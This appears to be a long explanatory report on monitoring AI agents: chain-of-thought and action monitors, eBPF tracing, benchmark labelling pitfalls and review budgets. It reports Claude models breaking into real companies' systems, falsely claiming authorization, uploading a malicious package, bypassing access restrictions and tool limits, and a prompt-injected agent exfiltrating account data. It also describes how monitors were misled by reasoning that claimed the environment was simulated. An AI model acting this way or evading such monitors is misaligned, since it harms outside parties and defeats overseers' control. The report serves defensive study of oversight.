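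| The reasons the agent gave | Its chain of thought and messages | Perhaps that the files looked unused |
| The purpose that its actions suggest | Tool calls and their effects | Empty the folder |

The agent might honestly state a reason that is wrong, or state a reason that has little to do with what it does next. In either case, a judge can find the problem by comparing the agent's actions with the user's request. The judge can do this without establishing why the agent acted as it did, although people will need to know that to prevent similar failures.

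Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security exercises. The instructions in each exercise said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic first disclosed three of the incidents in July 2026 and explained them mainly as a misunderstanding, because the models' reasoning often described the internet as part of a simulation. It later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said.

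One of the models, Claude Opus 4.7, was looking for a fictional company and attacked a real one with nearly the same name. Its chain of thought described the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. When the researchers paused the run and asked the model whether it had authorization, it answered yes in 75% of samples. When they then asked who had granted the authorization and whether it extended to a real company's systems, the model admitted every time that it had none. The answer a monitor gets about an agent's intent may therefore depend on how it words the question.

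The researchers got firmer evidence by changing what the model saw and rerunning it from the same point. The table shows how often Opus 4.7 then acted on the real company's system, counting page reads as actions.

| Change to the run | Share of reruns in which it acted on the system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
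| A note from the user that access was prohibited | 0% |

Evidence about permission made a large difference, but evidence that the company was real made almost none. This fits the reason the model gave in its chain of thought, that the target was real but within the exercise. Claude Mythos 5, by contrast, had repeatedly stated that its environment was simulated, but making the environment look more real did not meaningfully change its behaviour. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its stated belief is therefore a poor explanation of its behaviour.

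Such experiments take many reruns, so they are better suited to investigating a serious incident than to routine monitoring. A routine monitor has only one trajectory, which makes it important to record what the agent actually did.

### Linking a model's words to the computer's actions

An agent's own log can leave out most of what happened. It may record that the agent ran a script and that the script finished, but not that the script deleted a backup. Operating system events show the deletion but not what the user had asked for. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that collects both kinds of evidence and connects them.

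AgentSight uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the core of the operating system. One program reads the traffic between the agent and its language model, including the instructions and the model's replies, at the point where the computer encrypts or decrypts it. Another program records events such as starting a process, opening a file or connecting to a server. The developer doesn't have to change the agent's code.

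The monitor then links each reply to later events in three ways:

- It follows which process started which. If the agent opens a command line that starts a script, AgentSight attributes the script's actions to the agent.
- It looks for events that occur within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply.
- It matches names. If the reply contains a filename, a web address or a command that then turns up in a system event, the two probably belong together.

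None of these links is conclusive alone. An unrelated event can happen within half a second of a reply, and a script can act minutes later. Together they produce a much shorter record, which a second language model checks for actions that don't fit the task.

In one of three case studies, an agent was asked to build software. A web page it read contained hidden instructions, and the agent sent a file listing the computer's user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 recorded events to 37, and the second model classified the actions as inconsistent with the agent's goal. In another case, the second model detected an agent that kept repeating a failed search with the same wrong arguments.

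Running AgentSight slowed three programming jobs by an average of 2.9%. Three case studies can't establish a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. The monitor covers only the machine it runs on, so it could record that the coffee agent sent an order, but not what the supplier did with it. It also can't capture a hosted model's raw chain of thought from the traffic if the provider withholds it.

### A monitor that reads the chain of thought

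Companies that train models can read reasoning that most customers can't. In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for the coding agents its staff use. The monitor is a prompted GPT-5.4 Thinking. It receives everything the agent saw and did, including its chain of thought, and looks for behaviour that conflicts with what the user or the company wanted.

According to IT Brief UK, the monitor had by then been operating for five months and had read tens of millions of runs. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from tests in which staff provoked bad behaviour. No real conversation triggered an alert of the highest severity, which covers cases such as coherent scheming by a model.

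The monitor raised about 1,000 alerts in at least ten million runs, or at most one per 10,000, which is few enough for people to investigate each one. OpenAI gave no estimate of how many serious cases the monitor missed. The only check on misses in IT Brief UK's account is that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported independently. This suggests the monitor catches failures that people notice, but employees have little reason to report a run that looks successful. Having people read a random sample of unflagged runs would be a better check, although serious cases may be so rare that even a large sample contains none.

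If the monitor and the agent are built on similar models, both may have learned the same wrong idea of what is acceptable, and the monitor may then approve an action for the same reason the agent took it. A monitor from another developer might not share the error, but to use it the company would have to send its internal code and conversations to a competitor.

### Anthropic's retest on real incidents

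Tests on real incidents are rare because a company has to find the incident first. In September 2026, Anthropic ran several of its monitors on the records of three of the break-ins. None of these monitors had been active during the exercises.

One monitor works offline, reading runs after they finish. In it, Claude Opus 4.8 examines each action together with the agent's reasoning, and a second stage filters what it flags. Another monitor, the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode, checks an action before the agent carries it out and can deny it.

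| Model in the incident | Actions the offline monitor flagged | Actions auto mode would have denied |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | About 1% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About 50% during the attack | 55% |
| Internal research model | Enough to flag the incident; no rate given | 7% |

The incident that worried Anthropic most involved Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it. The offline monitor would probably have missed the incident, because it relied on statements in the model's chain of thought that the environment was simulated and classified the actions as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

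Reading the agent's reasoning can also help a monitor catch failures. The offline monitor flagged the internal research model's incident mainly because the model's reasoning described the harm. It did not flag the tool calls or their results, and Anthropic suggests that the harm may have been hard to recognize from the transcript alone. Without the reasoning, the monitor would probably have missed this incident but caught the one involving Mythos 5.

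A company with access to the reasoning could therefore run the monitor twice, once with the chain of thought and once without, and review a run if either version flags it. This would cost more and add false alarms. The company could also instruct the monitor to check statements such as "this is only a simulation" against the tool results. Anthropic plans to make its offline monitor more robust to biased reasoning, but the assessment includes no test of an improved version.

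Auto mode did poorly on the internal research model for a different reason. Its instructions exempted the intended activities of a security exercise from blocking, and this run looked unusually similar to a normal exercise. The exemption was reasonable for legitimate exercises, but the classifier couldn't detect from individual actions that the target was outside the exercise. The rates in the table are shares of actions, so they don't directly measure harm prevented. A classifier that denies 7% of actions could stop an attack if the attack depended on those actions, but Anthropic considers that too unreliable here.

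Two other kinds of monitor would have caught the behaviour. Live blocking monitors that Anthropic recently built to detect escapes from a test environment caught it reliably, although the assessment gives no rates. Anthropic's cyberattack classifiers would also have stopped all three runs, but largely because the instructions described an attack exercise. They flagged more than 40% of turns in each run, including many before the model had reached the internet. This makes them useful for stopping customers from using Claude in attacks, but they can't distinguish an authorized exercise from one that has gone wrong. Anthropic leaves them out of its security evaluations because they would flag too much.

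Three incidents are too few to rank these monitors, and all three came from the same outside partner's exercises. The test also included no ordinary runs, so it can't show how often the monitors raise false alarms. A 50% flag rate on a real attack would be much less impressive if the same monitor also flagged 20% of harmless security work.

Monitors may also have to rely more on actions and less on reasoning. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that the visible reasoning of frontier models is becoming less informative. Most customers of hosted models already have to judge runs without that reasoning, so the quality of their monitoring depends heavily on whether the judge has a record of what the agent was allowed to access. In the Opus 4.7 incident, a list of the systems in the exercise would have exposed the mistake at the first request to the real company, regardless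 of how the model had identified its target.

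## How monitors are tested and what their scores mean

To test a monitor, researchers have it score runs already labelled good or bad, without showing it the labels, and count how often its scores agree with them. High agreement can mean that the monitor is good, but it can also mean that the labels were easy to guess, that failures were far more common in the test than in a real business, or that the monitor had learned from other runs of the same tasks.

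### Where the labels come from

Most of the labels in these studies come from five sources, and each source gets some runs wrong.

| Source of the label | What it establishes | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Final database state | Whether the records ended up as expected | Passes a run that broke a rule on the way |
| Expected path written by an expert | Whether the agent took the planned steps | Fails a legitimate alternative |
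| Patterns in the agent's text | What the agent claimed | Misreads unusual wording |
| Injected error | Which step the researchers spoiled | The spoiled step may look artificial |
| Replay | Whether the run could still have succeeded from a given step | Relies on an accurate copy of the situation |

An agent's claims can't affect a label based on the final database, but such a label marks every corrupt success as good. If a monitor correctly flags the run in which an airline agent quoted $69 and the customer paid $209, the test counts a false alarm. Corrupt successes were common in the audit by Cao and colleagues, so a monitor that caught them all would look very imprecise.

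Judging agents against an expected path penalizes those that reach the goal another way. Labels based on Elkoussy and Perez's checks on the order of calls, for example, would mark much of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's correct work as bad. Pathak and colleagues used expected paths for some of their labels, which is one reason to be careful with their 98% accuracy.

Text patterns take little compute, but it is easy to construct messages that they mislabel. Advani's published patterns treat the words "has been" as a claim of completion. If a failed run ended with "Your refund request has been declined", the patterns would label it a false success, even though the agent was honest. A message that says "I am sorry for the delay" and then falsely confirms a refund would match both sets of patterns and be labeled ambiguous. Such cases are probably uncommon, because human annotators confirmed 92 of 100 sampled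 false successes. GPT-5, working from the same definitions, agreed with the annotators in 83.5% of cases, compared with 91.5% for the patterns.

### Errors that researchers insert

Inserting an error into a successful run seems to solve the labelling problem, since the researchers know exactly what they changed. Who&When Pro is a collection of 12,326 failed runs made this way. According to *ReCast* (2026), the collection includes a run only if the inserted error turned success into failure, so the researchers also know that the error mattered.

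The insertion can leave traces, however. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) trained a simple word-based classifier that reads the agent's reasoning one step at a time, without seeing the task or any other step. The classifier picked the faulty step in all 311 runs by ALFAgent, an agent that plays text-based games, and in 95% of 3,276 runs by another agent system, even though a reader can recognize a mistake such as declaring a book ready to be placed before finding it only by comparing steps. The words with the most weight included "already", "so" and "now".

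The ALFAgent runs contained an even simpler clue, because the recorded reasoning stopped at the faulty step in 310 of the 311 runs. This was a result of how the makers resumed each run after inserting the error. A rule that picks the last step with any recorded reasoning is therefore right 99.7% of the time, without using the content of any step.

Xu and Gao then tested whether judges use this clue. They filled the empty reasoning fields after the error with plausible text about the task and left the error where it was.

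| Judge | Correct on the original runs | Change after the added text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on the labels | 99.7–100% | −98 to −99 points |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the labels | 99.7–100% | −31 to −36 points |
| GPT-4.1, prompted only | 58.8% | −4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5, prompted only | 57.2% | −9 points |

The two small trained models would have beaten GPT-4.1 by 41 points on a leaderboard, but most of that lead depended on a side effect of inserting the faulty step, which wouldn't exist in a company's own logs. The word-based classifier's result is harder to interpret. The faulty step may carry traces of the insertion, or it may state its mistake plainly enough for a careful reader to notice. Xu and Gao's tests can't distinguish between these explanations.

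Results on inserted errors may also not carry over to mistakes agents make on their own. AgentForesight, the online monitor described earlier, was trained on AFTraj, a dataset that contains both kinds of error. Xu and Gao ran other methods on 163 failures from AFTraj and counted how often the first alarm identified the labelled turn.

| Method | 108 inserted errors | 55 natural failures | All 163 |
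|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based classifier, current turn only | 66% | 20% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 55% | 50% |
| Classifier on a model's activations | 78% | 31% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 55% | 61% |

The word-based classifier and GPT-4.1 tie overall only because the test contains about two inserted errors for every natural one. This ratio also puts the activation classifier first. Inserted errors make up 66% of the failures, and if they made up less than 63%, DeepSeek would lead.

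Some of the gap may come from the subject matter, since every coding failure in this test was inserted. Xu and Gao therefore compared 468 failures from agent tasks alone. A classifier that read the words of each turn found 64% of inserted errors, while one that saw only features such as the turn's position, length and format found 45%. Reading the words gave no advantage on natural failures, where the first classifier found 58% and the second 63%. A company choosing a monitor should give most weight to the column for natural failures, even though it rests on fewer runs.

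### Labels from replay

Replaying a failed run can show when the failure became unavoidable. Naagarajan and Streif checked, at every point in each failed customer-service run, whether the correct actions could still produce the right final database. The faulty step is the one after which they no longer could. This check needs no language model, because a program can apply the recorded actions to a fresh copy of the database.

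The result depends on how one tests whether a run could still succeed. Naagarajan and Streif applied the reference repair after each step of a coding agent's failed runs and reran the tests. They found that 7.6% of 198 runs contained a step that made success impossible. The share was 52.4% when they checked only whether the repair would still apply to the files. They also compared their method with tau2-bench's own verdicts on complete runs, and excluded the airline domain because the method disagreed with 20 of the 100 verdicts there.

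Another form of replay restarts a run from the middle, changes one thing, and lets the agent continue. This works only if the restored situation matches the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this in an environment where tools fail at random. They saved 24 situations, restored each one five times, and continued with a fixed sequence of actions. The five copies always matched each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 situations when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

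The saved copies left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decides which tool call fails. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that too, every copy matched the original. Comparing the copies only with each other would have missed the problem. The mismatch didn't change the final grade in any of the 24 cases, but no language model took part, so its effect on real labels is unknown. Exact replay may be impossible with a hosted model, in which case researchers need to repeat each continuation several times, with and without the change.

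### What happens when failures are rare

Even with perfect labels, a monitor's score can be misleading if the test contains many failures. In the test of Advani's word-frequency classifier, about 7% of runs were false successes, and the classifier caught 72% of them when it flagged 10% of runs.

Among 10,000 such runs, 700 are false successes. The monitor flags 1,000 of the runs, of which 504 are false successes and 496 are good. Those 496 are 5.3% of the 9,300 good runs.

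Now suppose the agent improves until only 0.1% of its runs are false successes, and the monitor doesn't change. It still catches 72% of the bad runs and flags 5.3% of the good ones.

| Share of false successes | Bad runs in 10,000 | Caught | Good runs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 700 | 504 | 496 | 50% |
| 1% | 100 | 72 | 528 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 7 | 533 | 1.3% |

The general formula is:

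```
precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

r   recall: share of bad runs flagged (here 0.72)
f   share of good runs flagged (here 0.053)
p   share of all runs that are bad
```

At a failure rate of 0.1%, reviewers would read about 75 runs for each real failure. To bring precision back to 50% without catching fewer failures, the monitor could flag only about one good run in 1,400. A test with a few hundred good runs is too small to show whether a monitor can do that.

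The calculation also slightly overstates the monitor's performance. Advani's test compared false successes with true successes and left out 1,114 failed runs with honest or ambiguous endings. A company's monitor would have to score those runs too, and would probably flag some of them.

The distortion can be large. Naagarajan and Streif's combined detector had a precision of 98% in their smaller collection, where 144 of 165 runs failed. With the same threshold, its precision would be 25% if 5% of runs failed and 6%, as worked out earlier, if 1% did.

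### Why a review budget is more informative than AUROC

AUROC stays the same whether a collection contains 700 bad runs or ten, so it is useful for comparing two monitors on collections with different failure rates. But a company can't use it to work out how many false alarms to expect.

Two monitors with the same AUROC can also differ greatly in how many bad runs they rank high enough for people to read. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 runs are bad and people have time to read 50. Monitor X gives five of the bad runs the highest scores and scatters the other five at random. Monitor Y scatters all ten at random through the top half. With either monitor, a bad run outscores 75% of the good runs on average, so the AUROC is 0.75. X's top 50 runs include at least five bad ones, while Y's would include none about nine times out of ten.

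Researchers can avoid this by fixing the number of runs that people will read and reporting how many bad ones they find. Advani reports recall for three flag rates. Applied to 10,000 runs with 700 false successes, they give these results:

| Runs reviewed | False successes found | Reviews for each additional one |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 357 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 504 | 3.4 |
| 2,000 | 623 | 8.4 |

A manager can compare the last column with the cost of leaving a customer without a refund. The figures are imprecise, since the 95% confidence interval for recall at 1,000 reviews runs from 63% to 80%. A business with a different failure rate would also have to recalculate them.

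### New tasks, models and customers

Researchers test a monitor on runs it was not trained on, and how they choose those runs can change the score a lot. The simplest method is a random split, which sets aside a random share of the runs for testing. But in tau2-bench many models attempted the same tasks, so a random split puts runs of the same task in both the training and test sets. A classifier can then score well by learning that runs involving a certain booking usually fail, without learning what a failure looks like.

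Advani tested one version of the classifier with several splits:

| What was new in the test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (random split) | 0.940 |
| The agent's model | 0.913 |
| The tasks | 0.825 |
| The domain (airline to retail or the reverse) | 0.665 |

The random split makes the monitor look much better than it would be on new requests. The score for new models is probably also too high, because the training set still included other models' runs of the same tasks. No split held out both tasks and models, but a company that switches to a new model while its customers keep bringing new requests would face both changes at once.

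A monitor's score can also depend on the age of its training data. Advani trained a classifier on 2024 runs by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the original tau-bench, then tested it on the newer models in tau2-bench. The classifier still recognized some false successes, with an AUROC of 0.73, but the agents' wording had changed.

Overlap between training and test data may have raised TrajAD's scores as well as PrefixGuard's. Each flawed run in TrajAD's dataset was made from a good run and shares its opening steps. Liu and colleagues held out 10% of the runs from each task for testing but don't mention keeping these pairs together, so the model may have trained on the good versions of some flawed runs in the test set.

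The people or models the agent talks to can also change. Naagarajan and Streif found a weakness in their text detector when they swapped one simulated customer for another. A test with a single simulated customer would not have revealed it.

Advani changed only the agent's style by having GPT-4o rewrite the last messages of 50 honest failures to claim success confidently. The classifier then rated 10 of the 50 as probable false successes. Those 10 verdicts were correct and the classifier missed the other 40, because the paper defines a failed run with a false claim of success as a false success. Advani, however, treats the 10 changed verdicts as a weakness. If a new model phrased its failures more confidently than the old one, the classifier might miss many of them.

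### Naming the faulty step

After a monitor flags a run, somebody has to find out where it went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark that tests whether language models can do this. It contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents that used the web and files to answer questions. An algorithm assembled the teams for 126 of the runs, and the other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team.

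The benchmark asks for the decisive error, defined as follows:

```
Z(run) = 1 if the run fails, 0 if it succeeds

step t is decisive if
    Z(run) = 1   and   Z(run with step t corrected) = 0

label = the earliest decisive step
```

The steps before t stay the same, and the later steps change as a result of the correction. Nobody carried out the experiment this definition describes. Instead, three experts read the logs and judged which correction would have made each run succeed, which took them about 84 hours in total. They were unsure about 15–30% of their own labels and settled those by discussion.

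Pakhomov and Nijkamp object to labels of this kind because a reader can't tell a mistake that caused the failure from one that occurred in the same run. A run often contains several mistakes that could be the cause. In TRAIL, a collection of 143 real agent traces, people marked more than one error in 81% of the traces, and the average was four. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents a benchmark of 289 expert-labelled items that accepts more than one valid answer.

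Early results on Who&When were poor. GPT-4o found the right step most often when it read a run one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake. With this method, it was right in 15–26% of runs by the generated teams, depending on whether it knew the correct answer to the question, and in 7–9% of runs by Magentic-One. When it read the whole run at once, it named the responsible agent in just over half of the runs but rarely found the right step. Accuracy also fell as runs got longer, and was close to zero for all three methods that Zhang and colleagues tried on runs of 93 to 130 steps.

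An approximate answer may be enough for an engineer. If an answer within five steps of the labeled error counts as correct, a monitor that read the whole run at once found 43% of the errors in Magentic-One's runs. A correct answer by this standard narrows a search through 100 steps to about ten.

When several agents may be at fault, some scoring rules can give a useless answer nearly the same score as a real attempt. On Aegis, a benchmark of conversations between agents, Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with a baseline that blames every agent. GPT-4.1 scored 50.0% and the baseline 49.2% on a version of F1 that gives partial credit. When only the exact set of faulty agents counted as correct, GPT-4.1 scored 20.7% and the baseline 1.5%.

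### When the last step is always a good guess

Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step as the faulty one, without reading any of the steps, was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time on three sets of customer-service failures. None of the methods they tested on those sets did as well, including a GPT-4o judge that saw every step.

The rule works because of how omissions were labelled. In an omission, no step makes the goal unreachable, so by convention the label goes to the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at or near the end. Most of the 596 failures were omissions, and replay had confirmed a faulty step in only 66.

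Naagarajan and Streif then looked at 38 failures in which replay had confirmed the step. In these runs, the labels fell near the middle on average, and the best position-only rule was right 44% of the time, compared with 43% for random guessing. Guessing scores this high because many of the runs are very short. Thirty-eight runs are too few to rank methods, but they do show that the 96% came mostly from the labelling convention.

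The convention also made judges look worse than they were. When Naagarajan and Streif told Mistral-Small-24B that the faulty step in an omission is the point where the agent gave up, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set and from 5% to 31% on another. Without that instruction, it tended to name much earlier steps. An engineer might prefer those answers, since an early misunderstanding may explain why the agent later gave up.

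### Subtracting the best position-only rule

To correct for position, Naagarajan and Streif subtract the accuracy of the best rule that ignores the content of the run:

```
lift = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best position-only rule
```

One position-only rule always names the first step, another the middle step and a third the last step. Suppose a benchmark has ten failed runs of five steps each, and the label is the last step in six runs, the middle step in three and the first step in one. The best rule is to always name the last step, which is right in 60% of runs. A method that is right in seven runs has an accuracy of 70%, but its lift over that rule is only 10 points. In a second benchmark of ten five-step runs, each of the five steps is the label twice, so every position-only rule scores 20%. A method that is right in five of those runs has an accuracy of 50% and a lift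 of 30 points, so it shows more skill than the first method despite its lower accuracy.

Choosing the best of three rules after seeing the labels would make the comparison slightly too strict, so Naagarajan and Streif also choose the rule on a random half of the runs and score it on the other half. This made little difference on their data.

They applied the correction to ten published results on Who&When. In the table, "clear advantage" means the 95% confidence interval for the lift lies above zero.

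| Method | Runs | Accuracy | Lift | Clear advantage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFFLES | Generated teams | 51.6% | +35.7 | Yes |
| AgenTracer-8B, given the correct answer | Generated teams | 42.9% | +27.0 | Yes |
| CORRECT | Generated teams | 38.1% | +22.2 | Yes |
| AgenTracer-8B, without the answer | Generated teams | 37.3% | +21.4 | Yes |
| Best original Who&When method | Generated teams | 25.4% | +9.5 | No |
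| CHIEF | Magentic-One | 29.3% | +17.2 | Yes |
| RAFFLES | Magentic-One | 27.6% | +15.5 | Yes |
| AgenTracer-8B | Magentic-One | 20.7% | +8.6 | No |
| CORRECT | Magentic-One | 17.2% | +5.1 | No |
| Best original Who&When method | Magentic-One | 8.6% | −3.4 | No |

The methods with an advantage on Magentic-One's longer runs do more than ask a model once. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), RAFFLES uses repeated exchanges between a judge and an evaluator, and CHIEF builds a graph of causal dependencies in several stages. AgenTracer is instead an 8-billion-parameter model trained on replays in which researchers changed part of a run, according to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026).

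RAFFLES is the only method in the table with a clear advantage on both sets of runs, but it picks the wrong step in nearly half of the short runs and almost three quarters of the long ones. An engineer could start reading a run at the step it picks, but could not rely on that step as a diagnosis.

The lift also depends on which rules count as position-only. For the generated teams, always naming the second step was right 26% of the time, more often than always naming the first, middle or last step. The best original method scores just below 26%, while RAFFLES, AgenTracer and CORRECT score well above it.

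In Naagarajan and Streif's tests, no method's lift on agent runs was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Six combinations of method and benchmark did pass, all using language models to look for the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. Position helps little there, so the correction does give credit to methods that read the content.

But subtracting a position-only score corrects for only one kind of shortcut. In the ALFAgent runs, a rule that picks the last or second-to-last step is right in 2 of 311 cases, so the subtraction would barely lower the small trained models' scores, even though those models depended on where the reasoning stopped. A related problem appeared in early tests with TrajAD, where models named the right step number up to about 71.5% of the time, often without identifying the error. Liu and colleagues therefore counted an answer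 as correct only if the model also described the error.

### What the benchmarks leave out

The runs in these tests are short compared with the jobs companies now give to agents. Runs by the generated teams in Who&When have at most ten steps, and Naagarajan and Streif's failed customer-service runs average five to ten. By contrast, the agents that Zeng and colleagues tested had hours to complete each request. On TRAIL, whose traces average about 32 steps, a GPT-4o judge never named the exact step that people had labelled, and it came within two steps in only 18% of traces. Little is known about how well current monitors do on runs with hundreds of steps.

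Most benchmarks also lack runs that are correct but unusual. Their correct runs usually come from a fixed list of tasks that agents attempt many times, and some collections, such as AgentForesight's, leave out untidy ones. A false-alarm rate measured on such runs probably understates the rate at a business whose customers make odd requests. The coffee company could collect runs that people have confirmed as both correct and unusual, such as a first order from a new supplier, and measure separately how many the monitor flags.

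Neither Qu and colleagues' collection nor TrajAD's shows how often agents exceed their authority in normal use. Qu and colleagues wrote their requests to give agents an opportunity to overstep, and half the runs in TrajAD's collection are bad by design. The precision of a monitor for out-of-scope actions depends on how common those actions are.

Measuring a monitor's recall directly would require people to read many runs. If one run in 1,000 contained an out-of-scope action, 10,000 runs would contain about ten. A monitor that caught seven of those ten would have a recall of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 35% to 93%. To collect 100 such runs for a more precise estimate, people would have to check around 100,000 runs, including those the monitor had not flagged.

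## Running a monitor in practice: coverage, delay and response

Few companies can have people read even a tenth of an agent's runs, so a practical monitor checks them in stages. Each stage costs more per run than the one before and handles fewer runs. The table shows these stages for a hypothetical service with 100,000 runs a month, 100 of them bad.

| Stage | Runs left | Bad runs among them |
|---|---|---|
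| The agent finishes its work | 100,000 | 100 |
| The logs capture 90% of runs | 90,000 | 90 |
| A cheap filter flags 5% of those | 4,500 | 72 |
| A judge reads the flagged runs and passes on 10% | 450 | 65 |
| People read the rest and confirm the failures they recognize | 58 | 58 |

The filter could be a set of rules, a distance from a baseline or a word-frequency classifier, all of which take milliseconds per run. Each stage loses at most a fifth of the bad runs that reach it, but together the stages lose 42 of the 100. People can correct the judge's false alarms, but they never see the 18 failures that the filter discarded. The filter should therefore have a loose threshold, because a false alarm at that stage adds one call to a judge, while a missed failure stays hidden unless somebody complains.

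Once a reviewer confirms a failure, staff have to stop the agent if it is still running, undo what they can and tell the people affected. Automatic repair can do part of this, mainly when a fixed check has identified the error. If the reviewer dismisses the flag, they should record the reason so that someone else can check it later.

### Blocking an action or reviewing it afterwards

The stages above can take hours or days, which is too slow for an irreversible payment. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that follows an agent as it works, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or escalates to a person. (Partnership on AI is a non-profit coalition of companies, researchers and civil-society groups.) The paper offers a framework for deciding which agents need this faster monitoring, based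 on three factors.

| Factor | More need for live checks | Less need |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes: how serious a failure would be | Handling financial data, affecting someone's health, changing critical code | Scheduling, summarizing, writing a short biography |
| Reversibility: how easily someone can undo it | Payments, deletions, sent messages | Work in a test environment |
| Affordances: what the agent's design lets it do | Choosing and combining tools freely, keeping memory between sessions | Following a fixed workflow with set tools |

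The framework recommends several layers of checks, before actions, during execution and across steps, because no single control catches everything. It also warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent. It sets no thresholds, but a rough calculation can turn stakes and reversibility into a decision about a flagged action:

```
hold the action if   p × H  >  (1 − p) × D

p   chance that a flagged action is bad (the monitor's precision)
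H   extra harm if people discover a bad action only afterwards
D   cost of delaying a good action
```

Suppose 12% of the flags on the coffee agent's orders are correct, delaying a good order costs $15, and the supplier takes no returns, so a wrong order costs $600. Letting a flagged order through then costs an average of $72 and holding it costs an average of $13, so the company should hold it. If the supplier accepts cancellations until the evening for a $20 fee, the average cost of letting the order through falls to $2.40, and it is cheaper to send the order and review it the same day. This works only if somebody reads the flag before the evening, because a wrong order caught the next morning costs $600 again.

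A company can also make the action easier to undo. It can send orders in one batch at the end of the day, or have the agent move files to a holding folder instead of deleting them. A slower, more careful monitor is then good enough.

The harm caused by delay varies just as much. Stopping an agent during a test usually wastes only the test, so a company can block actions there on weak evidence. Stopping an agent while it is changing a customer's flight does much more harm.

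### The runs that nobody checked

Anthropic's record in 2026 is the most detailed public account of how such a system works inside a large company, and the company's first problem was coverage. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had been building up its monitoring of internal agents but had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The four break-ins described earlier happened in a partner's evaluations.

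Anthropic found three of the four incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet during a cybersecurity evaluation. It relied on a search by AI agents so that it could disclose the results quickly, but the search missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Staff came across the set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. The set contained the fourth incident. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, and this had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

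The company then cast a much wider net, in two stages:

1. An automated scan searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses.
2. Claude read the 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that the first stage had flagged.

This scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. People could not have done the second stage, because even at five minutes per transcript it would have taken about 770,000 hours, or a year's work for about 380 people.

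Finding the known incidents again is a useful check but a weak measure of recall, because they comprised only seven runs and Anthropic knew what they looked like when it began the wider search. The first-stage filter was also suited to only one question. If an agent invented a refund or deleted a colleague's backup, its log might contain no web address, and the filter might discard the run before Claude read it.

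After the July disclosures, Anthropic also added a live classifier that looks for a model aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape it or unexpectedly getting internet access. When it detects one of these, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

Anthropic now runs a similar classifier in its training environments, but had to modify it so that models wouldn't have an incentive to evade it. If a model lost points whenever the classifier caught it, training could teach it to evade detection rather than avoid the forbidden action.

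Anthropic extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents, and is building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection. Those controls may improve coverage more than a better classifier would, because even a perfect monitor can't flag a run that never passes through it. Anthropic also asks partners who test its unreleased models without the usual cybersecurity safeguards to monitor every run live. The partner's monitor should have information on which systems are part of the exercise, and should alert a person and end the run if a model goes beyond them.

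### Correct flags that people dismissed

A flag is useful only if the person who receives it makes the right decision. Anthropic had trouble with this when it reviewed its *training environments*, the scored tasks on which a model practises. Automated monitors looked for environments that were broken or that let a model score highly by cheating, and a person had to rule on each flag. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and problems were arising faster than it could filter or fix them.

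In April, Anthropic froze changes to these environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of those in use and reinstated them only after fixing them. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic doesn't say how many times this happened or why. Its remedy is to tighten the criteria for dismissing a flag.

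These flags concerned training tasks, but people who review agents' runs can make the same error. In the invented service above, about 86% of the runs that reach a person are good. A reviewer who has just dismissed six in a row may expect the seventh to be good too, especially if the agent ended with a confident message. The company can measure how often reviewers dismiss bad runs by having a second person reread some of the dismissed ones. It can also add known bad runs to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch.

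### A false tip to the police

In October, Anthropic disclosed another group of failures from its own tests and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
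- It used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its tool for fetching web pages.

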